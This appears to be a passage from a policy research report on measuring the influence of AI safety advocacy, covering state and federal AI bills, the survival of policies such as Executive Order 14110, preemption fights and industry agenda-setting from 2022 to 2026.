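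Most AI bills fail, so any count of the bills a group helped introduce should also give the number enacted. GW Regulatory Studies Center counts nearly 1,200 AI bills introduced in the states and 150 enacted, or about one in eight. Other counts use different definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills in 42 states in 2025 that could affect private companies' development or use of AI. Langehennig and Roney (2026) identified 3,124 state AI bills in a much larger collection, but classified one in four as purely procedural, such as bills to create a task force or order a study. If a group helped write ten bills and two passed, how successful it looked would depend on whether those two were safety laws or requests for reports.

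### When matching words mislead

An advocate's draft and a bill can match because both copied a third document. SB 53's sponsors, the governor's experts and the companies could all have used terms from earlier laws or government standards. Researchers can reduce this problem by removing every sequence that was public before the draft. If six of the ten shared sequences left in the earlier example came from a federal standard, only four would be possible evidence that the bill's author used the group's draft.

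Companies may also have written text that advocates later promoted. A safety group might turn a company's published framework into a model law, and a legislator might copy the model. The group would deserve some credit for getting the text into law, but not for inventing the policy. An amendment written by a company can end up in a bill that safety groups sponsor, as happened with SB 1047. Crediting the sponsors with every clause in the final text would count these concessions as their achievements.

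Advocates can also influence a bill that shares none of their wording. Hertel-Fernandez reports that Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled taking ideas from ALEC meetings as a young legislator. Thompson said he would "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'" California's legislative lawyers may also rewrite an advocate's proposal to fit existing law. Software that compares the meaning of sentences can find some of these paraphrases, but it will also produce more false matches between bills on the same subject.

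A bill can keep almost all of an advocate's words but lose the duty they created. A 100-word provision contains 96 five-word sequences. Changing "shall" to "may" in the middle breaks only five of them, leaving about 95% intact, but developers no longer have to do anything. Raising the company size at which a law applies can have a similar effect, and changes only one number. People therefore have to read the matching passages and record separately who must act, what they must do and what happens if they refuse.

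## How long policy wins last

A clause that advocates get into a law can lose its effect if a later government repeals it, stops funding it or declines to enforce it. Researchers need to check durability on four levels, because a policy can survive on one and fail on another.

| Level | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Is the law, order or rule still valid? | Official registers, court rulings |
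| Money and staff | Can officials carry it out? | Budgets, vacancies |
| Enforcement | Do people who break it face consequences? | Investigations, fines |
| Original purpose | Does it still do what its supporters wanted? | Mandates, work plans, published results |

Legal force is the easiest level to check, but it can overstate or understate how much of a policy survives. In 2017 Republicans in Congress failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, but they cut the penalty for going without health insurance to $0, as the political scientist Jordan Ragusa recounts in *Undoing Past Policies*. The requirement to have insurance stayed in law with nothing to enforce it.

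The effects of a policy can also outlast its legal basis. In 2015 President Obama ordered police forces to return tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and some other military equipment. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the Defense Department had scrapped most of what the police had handed back, so the revocation changed little.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, after 448 days. At least one opponent credited the safety movement with the order. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Bob Gourley, a former technology chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who was glad to see the end of an order that "AI doomers & decels worked so hard to put in place". "Decels" are people who want to slow AI down. An opponent's attribution is weak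 evidence of influence, and other things also influenced Biden. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) reports that, according to Biden's deputy chief of staff, a Tom Cruise film about a rogue machine had added to the president's worries.

Much of the order required federal agencies to write reports and guidance, and they had finished most of that work before Trump took office. Its main requirement for companies, based on the Defense Production Act, was that developers of the most powerful models share safety-test results and other details with the government.

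Accounts differ on how fully this duty had taken effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it was in effect until the revocation. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* that the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it. Both could be right if officials used the Act to question companies directly while preparing a permanent rule. The public knows little about what the companies handed over.

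| Part of the order | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Developers' reports on their most powerful models | Ended with the order; the permanent rule never took effect |
| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers who train large models | Never got beyond a draft rule of January 2024 |
| Agency reports and a guide to the risks of generative AI | Complete before the revocation |
| Guidance on how agencies use and buy AI | Outlived the order by ten weeks, until replacements came out |
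| A pilot scheme to give researchers computing power | Lost its founding document, but had funding bodies and a schedule to January 2026 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Continued under the Commerce Department's own authority |
| National emergency over malicious hacking, declared in an earlier order that 14110 amended | Still in force |

Completed work was safer than unfinished work, but it could still be undone. Trump's revocation order, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), directed two senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* cites a software industry lobbyist's view that finished items would probably stay unless agencies tried to replace them. Nobody has to maintain a published report, so it is harder to undo than guidance for agencies. The White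 House budget office replaced its two main AI memos on 3 April 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*.

The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation of Biden's AI order. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, this was because the Commerce Department had created the institute under powers it already held. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) instead describes the institute as a product of the order, and the two were announced almost together. Americans for Responsible Innovation had campaigned for the institute and was writing in Trump's first week, so its account of what would survive was partly a hopeful forecast. It expected the institute to get at least a new name and a focus on innovation, and both changes were made in June 2025.

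The reporting duty failed on all four levels. The institute, now called CAISI, kept its legal existence and budget, but its new mission and the reported order to stop publishing make it disputable whether it kept its original purpose.

### Two sets of duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024. AI safety groups care most about the duties it places on companies that develop general-purpose models. These companies must document their models, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them a year later. By the end of October 2026 it had held that power for only three months, which is too short to judge enforcement.

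The other set covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before then, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for makers of products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. The high-risk duties remain law, but nobody has to comply with them yet.

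The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so the delay is at most a minor setback for AI safety advocacy in the narrow sense. It is a serious setback under the broad definition, because groups that worry about discrimination in hiring or lending must wait more than a year longer for the rules they wanted.

### A survival estimate from seven policies

Most of these policies are still in force, so an average lifetime would be a poor summary of how long they last. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, deals with this problem. Researchers record when each policy started, what counts as its end, and when they stopped observing it. They treat a policy that is still in force at that point as "censored", meaning that it lasted at least until then.

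The Kaplan–Meier method then estimates the share of policies that survive beyond a given age. At each age when a policy ended, researchers calculate:

share surviving that age = 1 − (policies that ended ÷ policies still in force and under observation just before)

They multiply the results for all such ages up to the age of interest. A young policy counts only up to the age it has reached.

The sample below includes policies that a government adopted between January 2023 and October 2026, that deal at least partly with severe risks from the most capable AI models, and that contain measures safety groups had publicly sought or welcomed. Each policy starts on the day it is signed, is launched or takes effect, and ends when it loses legal force. Observation stops on 31 October 2026.

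| Policy | Start | Days observed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 448 | Ended |
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | 1 November 2023 | 1,095 | In force |
| UK AI Safety Institute, now AI Security Institute | 2 November 2023 | 1,094 | In force |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 1 August 2024 | 821 | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 397 | In force |
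| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | about 315 | In force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 117 | In force |

Only one of the seven policies ended, after 448 days. None of the three state laws had reached that age, so the calculation uses the other four policies. One of those four ended, so the estimated share surviving beyond 448 days is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Counting the policies still in force would give six out of seven, or 86%. That is too high because it gives an Illinois law less than four months old the same weight as an institute that has lasted three years.

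The estimate falls if a policy also counts as ended when it loses its original purpose. Suppose a researcher decides that the US institute lost its original purpose on 3 June 2025, when it became CAISI after 580 days. Three policies were still under observation at that age, so the estimate becomes 75% × (1 − 1/3), or 50%. If the researcher also measures the age of the EU duties from August 2025, when they began to apply, the duties have not reached 580 days and the estimate drops to 37.5%.

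The selection rule matters just as much. It leaves out the budget office's memo on how agencies use AI because the memo isn't about the most capable models. That memo lasted 371 days, from 28 March 2024 to 3 April 2025. Adding it to the original sample would cut the share lasting more than 448 days from 75% to 62.5%.

So few cases show very little. Even if the four oldest policies were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval around 75% would run from about 19% to 99%. They are neither a random sample nor independent, since one election led to both the end of Biden's order and the change at the US institute.

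### How often governments undo policies

Political scientists have studied much larger samples. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, used survival analysis to study the revocation of executive orders between 1937 and 2013. She later wrote, in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, that orders last longer when the president who issued them was in conflict with Congress, because such orders tend to be better drafted and to have wider agreement. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 while Republicans held the House, so this finding suggests it should have been relatively durable.

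A later study, *Executive Action that Lasts*, casts doubt on how reliable that finding is. Lowande and Poznansky corrected errors in Thrower's data and first got broadly similar results, but many of the estimated effects grew, shrank or reversed when they changed the control variables. The most robust predictor of revocation was disagreement between the president who signed the order and a later one, so Biden's order was plainly vulnerable.

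Presidents had revoked about 1,600 of the roughly 6,500 executive orders in the corrected data, or one in four. *Between Two Fires* reports that presidents revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and altered half. Many of these revocations were housekeeping. An order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 revoked more than 360 others, which the White House called obsolete or inactive. An order's average chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term was only about 11%, and it was 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party.

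These averages would have badly understated the risk of revocation in January 2025. On his first day, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's actions, including 67 of the 162 executive orders Biden had signed (about 41%). When he took office in 2017, he revoked just 11 of Obama's executive orders. Because Trump revoked so many orders at once in 2025, the loss of Order 14110 is weak evidence that the safety movement in particular had lost standing, although he had singled the order out in his campaign platform.

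Laws are harder to undo. Ragusa and Nate Birkhead compared types of bill introduced in Congress over 60 years and found that repeals were the least likely to pass. Legislators have little to bargain over, because a repeal just restores the old policy. People who benefit from the law will fight to keep it, and the party that passed it will defend its record.

Congress does repeal major laws, mainly for partisan reasons. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), based on major repeals from 1877 to 2012, reports that repeals are most likely when a united majority has just come to power after a long time in the minority. For landmark laws passed since the 1950s, the risk of repeal rises for up to ten years after passage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Handicapping GOP prospects of repealing Obamacare in the 114th Congress*. Ragusa finds that the risk drops sharply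 after that.

If state laws follow the same pattern, SB 53 and the RAISE Act have not yet reached the years when repeal is most likely, so their survival so far is little evidence that they will last. Democrats have controlled both states' governments since the laws passed, so neither law has faced a hostile new majority. The more immediate danger to both is federal preemption, which the research on repeal does not cover.

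The two institutes are more like government programmes than laws. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that a federal programme has a 4–5% chance of being altered or ended in each of its first ten years. He was citing a study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who also found that changes in the party make-up of Congress strongly affect how long programmes last. At that rate, 86–88% of programmes would survive unchanged for three years and 60–66% for ten. An institute that lasts three years has therefore done only what most programmes do, even if it has few supporters in government.

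### Durability as evidence of influence

A policy that outlives the government that created it may show deeper influence than one that depends on a friendly president. *Persistent Unilateral Action* sets out a theory in which a president acts alone on behalf of a weak group, the policy strengthens the group, and opposition softens, so that later presidents find the policy harder to reverse. An AI testing institute could have this effect if it trained specialists and if companies came to rely on its results.

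Some policies survive because nobody bothers to end them. Most executive orders are never revoked, and some that are still in force have already served their purpose. A policy is also more likely to last if it demands little. SB 53 requires much that leading developers already did voluntarily, so they have less reason to seek its repeal than they would if it imposed strict liability. Opponents may also be saving their effort to push for a federal law that would override all the state laws at once.

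A policy's strictness may shorten its life. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other Trump supporters attacked Biden's order for the government scrutiny it brought, which was also what safety groups valued in it. Ranking policies only by how long they lasted would penalise those that required the most of companies. Suppose a strict order moves policy ten points towards a safety group's ideal for 1.2 years, while a mild law moves it two points for five years. Multiplying points by years gives the shorter-lived order 12 and the law 10.

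A policy's survival is more informative when its opponents had both a reason and the power to end it. The US AI Safety Institute comes closest to this condition. The administration that took office in January 2025 was hostile to Biden's AI policy and could have closed the institute without Congress, but kept it. Safety groups have some claim to credit, because Americans for Responsible Innovation and a technology trade association had led a coalition of more than 45 organisations that asked Congress to establish the institute in law.

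However, that coalition also included Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, so industry demand or national security could explain both the institute's survival and its budget. Documents from the 2025 review of Biden's AI policies could help distinguish these explanations if they show whether anyone proposed closing the institute and who argued against it.

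## Agenda-setting, blocked decisions and influence that leaves no record

When a government closes an agency or passes a law, researchers can find the document and ask who wanted it. They have much less to work with when a legislator decides not to introduce a bill, or a committee chair never schedules one. This matters for AI safety advocacy because the two most important facts about federal AI law are that Congress has not overridden state AI laws and has not passed a binding law on frontier models.

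### Three faces of power

In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by following decisions on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations. He recorded who proposed each policy, who opposed it and who got their way. For Dahl, A has power over B if A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method misses issues that powerful people keep off the agenda. They called the result a nondecision. If a committee chair quietly refuses to schedule a bill on AI liability, nobody votes on it, so a study of votes will find no conflict.

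Steven Lukes added a third face of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), in which people shape what others want or think possible so that nobody asks for a change. A senator who believes that AI development is inevitable will not propose a pause, whether or not anyone lobbies against one. Leach found this assumption among both industry witnesses and senators in her study of hearings.

Influence can also work through anticipated reaction, a term from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. A legislator might drop a bill because of how they expect a donor, a governor or the White House to respond, even though none of them has said anything. Each form of influence should leave some trace, and for each, some finding would count as evidence that it did not occur.

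| Form of influence | Hypothetical AI case | Observable trace | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed decision | A safety group persuades senators to reject preemption | Senators change position after the group contacts them | They had announced the same position before any contact |
| Nondecision | A chair shelves a liability bill at a company's request | Emails, or staff who remember the request | The chair also shelves similar bills that no company opposes |
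| Anticipated reaction | A legislator drops a bill for fear of attack advertisements | Notes from the time; legislators facing election drop more bills than others do | Legislators who are about to retire drop just as many |
| Shaped belief | Officials come to think that nobody can slow AI | The belief spreads first among officials who heard the argument | Officials who never heard it hold the belief just as strongly |

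Critics such as Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger doubted that anyone could test claims about nondecisions. Countless things do not happen, and a researcher can blame any of them on whoever already looks powerful. This is a good objection to claims that no evidence could disprove, but comparing cases can partly answer it. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted pollution controls in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to US Steel, which dominated Gary and hardly needed to lobby. If company towns had generally acted as early as other cities, his explanation would have failed. He could not fully rule out that Gary's residents understood the choice and preferred secure jobs to cleaner air.

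Evidence of hidden influence can also surface late, as when lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release their internal files in the 1990s. The Trump administration's voluntary framework for AI security could become a similar case. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that the White House outlined the framework to a handful of technology companies in August 2026 without publishing the details. More than two dozen advocates, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked to see it, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for its release. Dated drafts could show whether the companies changed the framework before advocates knew what it contained.

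### The fight over state AI laws

Preemption offers unusually good evidence because its supporters have tried to establish it often and publicly. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) cover most of the attempts in the table.

| Date | Attempt | Intended effect | Result by early December 2026 |
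|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | A ten-year ban on state AI regulation | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | Proposed addition to the annual defence policy law | Override of state AI laws | Congress left it out |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits against states; loss of some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws | Task force in place; no override |
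| 20 March 2026 | White House legislative framework | A "minimally burdensome" national standard | Congress has not enacted it |
| June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | A three-year freeze on state AI laws | Sponsors drew a narrower bill from it |
| 1 July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement | Declares that state laws such as Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal regulation | Commission sought comments |
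| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new state duties on AI developers in three areas | One sponsor is rewriting it |

The 99–1 vote exaggerates how strongly senators opposed preemption. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was bound to fail. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new preemption language by November. Before the vote, 47 Democrats and allied independents opposed the moratorium, so its opponents needed only four of the 53 Republicans to remove it. A group that claims credit should therefore show that it helped to win over one of the first four, since most of the other Republicans made no difference to the result.

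Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium in letters to Congress. Child-safety groups, musicians, unions and civil-rights organisations campaigned against it, as did AI safety groups including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The decisive break came when Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years. She spoke about protecting children and creative artists, not about catastrophe. The safety groups are more likely to have had influence through Josh Hawley, another Republican opponent, because he had heard Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio testify in 2023. But Hawley had also fought technology companies for years on other grounds.

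If the AI safety groups had stayed out, the moratorium would probably still have failed. The governors alone gave Republican senators a respectable reason to oppose it, and defending existing laws is easier than passing new ones. The safety groups could have contributed by alerting other organisations to the clause early or supplying arguments. To establish that, researchers would need to know who first told the governors' and attorneys general's offices about the clause.

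Some of the opposition was also conditional. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call that the main complaint about the moratorium was "you can’t preempt something with nothing". A senator who objected for that reason might accept preemption once Congress offered a national standard, even one weaker than California's law.

### A bill that could separate the allies

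The FRONTIER Act could show how much power the safety groups have without their allies. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with a few colleagues. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill taken from the broader Great American AI Act. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk among its requirements, with heavier duties for larger developers.

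In return, states could not impose new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still protect minors, regulate companies and people who use AI, and enforce laws that apply to every industry. These exceptions would give child-safety and civil-rights groups much of what they had defended in 2025, and would mainly leave state rules on frontier developers exposed. If Congress rejected the July version because it displaced those rules, the safety groups would have a much stronger claim to influence than the 99–1 vote gives them. If it passed easily, their earlier success would seem to have depended on the other groups' support.

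Congress may never take that vote. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaces the clause with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

The timing suggests that the election did more than lobbying to change the clause. Trahan had co-sponsored the July version and revised it only after her party won the House. Advocates may have influenced the earlier narrowing of the bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the draft's three-year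 freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The sponsors introduced the narrower bill five weeks later, so the place to look for evidence of advocates' influence would be their correspondence from those weeks.

Opponents of preemption also want to protect different things. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican and one of the 203 signatories, says states should keep control over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). An AI safety group could accept that division only if the federal rules were strong.

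Delay also helps the defenders of state law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, who says preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits because states keep passing different laws. Safety groups that delayed preemption by even a few months in 2025 may therefore have also made it harder to pass later, since California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier AI laws within about a year of the Senate vote.

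### Threats, withdrawn bills and deterrence

Fiefia's own bill, HB 286, is the best-documented case of a safety proposal that died before a final decision. It would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable".

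Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill then died in the Senate, whereas Keith writes that Fiefia withdrew it. He may have withdrawn it after seeing that Senate leaders would not let it through. Either way, the letter is a rare written record of pressure, which a telephone call would not have left. It gave no detailed reasons, and Fiefia told NPR (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026) that he had already heard about the administration's concerns. It is unknown whether any AI company had asked the White House to intervene.

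The pressure stopped the bill, but its author, Fiefia, defeated a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5% in the June primary and plans to reintroduce the bill. NPR found that Republican legislators in Pennsylvania and Texas were also still working on AI laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the president warned them not to. However, these legislators had chosen to speak to reporters, and any who had been frightened off by the warning would have had little reason to do so.

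Colorado is a more ambiguous case. In May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original, and the state replaced it before any court ruled. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Fear of losing in court could explain the retreat, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had postponed it in 2025, before the executive order that set up the federal task force.

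*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's super PACs as trying to defeat lawmakers who push for tougher rules and to secure a single national framework. If the purpose is deterrence, their win rate does not measure their influence, because a threat can also affect legislators who are never targeted. There is some early evidence that politicians notice such threats. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert told Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, that many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. This is one person's impression of what officials thought, and it does not show that any of them gave in to the threat.

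Some legislators may be deterred from introducing AI bills even while the total number of state AI bills grows. Suppose legislators introduced 20 frontier AI bills last year and planned 40 this year, but dropped ten of them after seeing the campaign against Alex Bores. The count would still rise to 30. To look for deterrence, researchers could interview legislators who asked state lawyers to draft a frontier AI bill but did not introduce it. They could also check whether legislators planning to run for Congress became less likely to introduce such bills, compared with colleagues without such plans, after Leading the Future began work in August 2025.

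### No federal law and a voluntary accord

Congress's failure to regulate frontier AI suits companies that oppose regulation, but it does not prove that they caused it, since most bills fail in Congress. In 2025 Congress did pass the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Large technology companies supported it. This fits the view that Congress can legislate on AI when industry agrees, but the act also dealt with an easier subject and had the support of the president's wife.

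Some nondecisions have little to do with industry. Democrats have discussed creating a select committee on AI with the power to summon witnesses. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. If the House never creates the committee, a researcher who assumes AI companies blocked it could easily be wrong.

The companies' own positions also complicate the idea of an industry veto. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI publicly called for mandatory national safety requirements and urged congressional offices to act. LaCasse reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were then negotiating a bipartisan bill, largely in response to the warning from the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. But public support for regulation is weak evidence of what a company wants, since many firms are much less supportive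 in private, according to Wei and colleagues. To judge what OpenAI wants, a researcher would need its comments on the text of a bill.

Nineteen days after news of those talks, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

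The accord is a partial success for safety advocates by the measure of preference attainment. Outside audits had been removed from the California and New York bills, and the six companies have now accepted them in principle. But the advocates' influence on the accord is much harder to establish, because the AI attacks of that summer gave the companies and the president reasons to act.

The accord could also be a substitute for legislation. The best evidence would be if a senator who had supported the bipartisan bill then cited the accord as a reason to wait. The dates alone prove little, because the talks might have stalled anyway. Since September, officials have continued to consider binding rules that would go further than the accord. Jay Clayton's federal task force is looking at mandatory incident reports, and Trahan's rewritten bill would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems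 that help build their successors.

Postponement therefore fits the evidence best so far. The new Congress will be a stronger test. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, so a bill that faces a filibuster will need at least four Republican votes, and then Trump's signature. If fewer than four Republicans support such a bill and the others cite the accord, the accord will have worked as a substitute after all.

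### Evidence on industry's agenda-setting

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, asking experts on AI policy which channels of industry influence mattered most. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, 11 with people at American universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with experts in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

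Interviewees named agenda-setting in 15 of 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in ten. They described companies steering officials towards competition with China, or turning political questions into technical ones on which the companies had more expertise. One former congressional aide compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

This measure of attributed influence has the usual weaknesses. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered. This may have prompted people to mention agenda-setting. The sample was small, came partly from the researchers' contacts, and excluded the companies that could have disputed the claims. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, that is, bent it to serve private interests over the public's.

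The interviews count against the common suspicion that Anthropic and other companies support regulation to hold back competitors. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy this way, and one of them thought the cost of training the largest models already kept rivals out. Most feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none. The interviews took place in early 2024, so they are weak evidence of what the companies wanted from the bills of 2026.

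Agenda-setting by companies and by safety advocates can also look the same. Some interviewees worried that voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what the company's models can do, would become the default for regulation. Many safety advocates had promoted policies of this kind. If a state law later copies one, researchers could record it as industry capture or as a success for the safety movement, depending on whom they credit with the idea.

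In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news reports instead of interviews. They drew on earlier research and media coverage to list 27 ways companies can capture regulation. They tested the list on 25 articles, then applied it to 75 more from Reuters. The articles covered the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.

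The 100 articles contained 249 instances. The most common categories were attempts to shape discussion and knowledge, and evasion or contentious interpretation of existing law. Companies and governments most often justified such conduct by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation. In a more recent example of the first claim, an economist at the trade group CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

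Birhane and colleagues count instances of capture in news articles, which don't show that a decision changed, and they say that they do not measure how much capture occurs. Their average of 2.5 instances per article could reflect what journalists find newsworthy. They also make broad judgments, such as writing that Trump's executive order banned state AI regulation, although only Congress can override state law. Their list is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as evidence of how often companies succeed.

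### Did warnings of catastrophe displace present harms?

Critics accuse AI safety advocates of agenda-setting too, arguing that talk of extinction drew attention away from discrimination, surveillance, low pay and stolen data. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) sets out how companies might benefit from warnings of catastrophe, which make their products look powerful, give their executives a leading role in discussions, and let them call for rules on hypothetical systems while avoiding rules on existing ones. Academics and campaigners could then promote corporate interests without meaning to.

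The best evidence on public opinion suggests that worry about catastrophic AI risk does not displace worry about immediate harms. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some of whom read headlines about catastrophic risk while others read about immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. A few headlines influence people much less than years of campaigning, but if worry about one risk simply replaced worry about another, the experiments should have shown some sign of it.

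Media coverage supports the same conclusion. In Swedish newspapers, coverage of short-term risks grew faster than coverage of long-term ones. Extinction was not among the three leading narratives that Birhane and colleagues found, although the articles they studied included coverage of Britain's 2023 summit, where catastrophic risk was a main subject. Companies seem to have relied more on arguments about innovation and competition with China than on fear of their own products.

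Legislators are a harder case because their time is limited in a way that public concern is not. Some recent decisions fit the displacement charge. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring software but kept its duties for general-purpose models on schedule. Colorado weakened its law on discrimination in the same year that Illinois passed one on catastrophic risk. But safety groups had not campaigned for either retreat, and both followed pressure from business. The FRONTIER Act is nearly the reverse case, since it would protect many state rules on present harms and restrict those on frontier developers.

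A falling share of attention would not establish displacement either. If a committee held nine hearings on present harms and one on catastrophe in one year, then 14 and six in the next, the share on present harms would fall from 90% to 70% even though the number of those hearings rose by more than half. Critics would have a better case if they found a hearing or bill on present harms that a committee had planned and then dropped to make room for one on catastrophe. Committee calendars and staff recollections could provide that evidence.

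## Comparing the indicators from 2022 to 2026

AI politics grew so much between 2022 and 2026 that AI safety advocates could have become more active and still lost influence relative to other groups. A committee, for example, can hold more hearings on a subject while giving it a smaller share of its time. A single trend is also misleading because new people came to power, researchers and officials changed their categories and vocabulary, and advocates learned which numbers impress funders.

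### Counts and shares

A hypothetical AI safety group with five federal lobbyists in 2022 and ten in 2025 would have doubled its team. Its share of lobbying could have risen or fallen, depending on which of Tanglis and O'Grady's totals a researcher divides by.

| Compared with | 2022 | 2025 | Change in the group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyist-client pairs on AI | 5 of 1,672 (0.30%) | 10 of 6,110 (0.16%) | −45% |
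| Individual AI lobbyists | 5 of 1,332 (0.38%) | 10 of 3,570 (0.28%) | −25% |
| All federal lobbyists | 5 of 12,663 (0.04%) | 10 of 13,699 (0.07%) | +85% |

The number of client-lobbyist pairs grew to about 3.65 times its original level, so a group that only doubled its lobbyists kept about 55% (2 ÷ 3.65) of its original share. It would have needed 18 lobbyists to keep pace. Pairs are the best comparison here because each of a client's lobbyists counts as one pair. The comparison with all federal lobbyists shows only that the group grew faster than lobbying in general.

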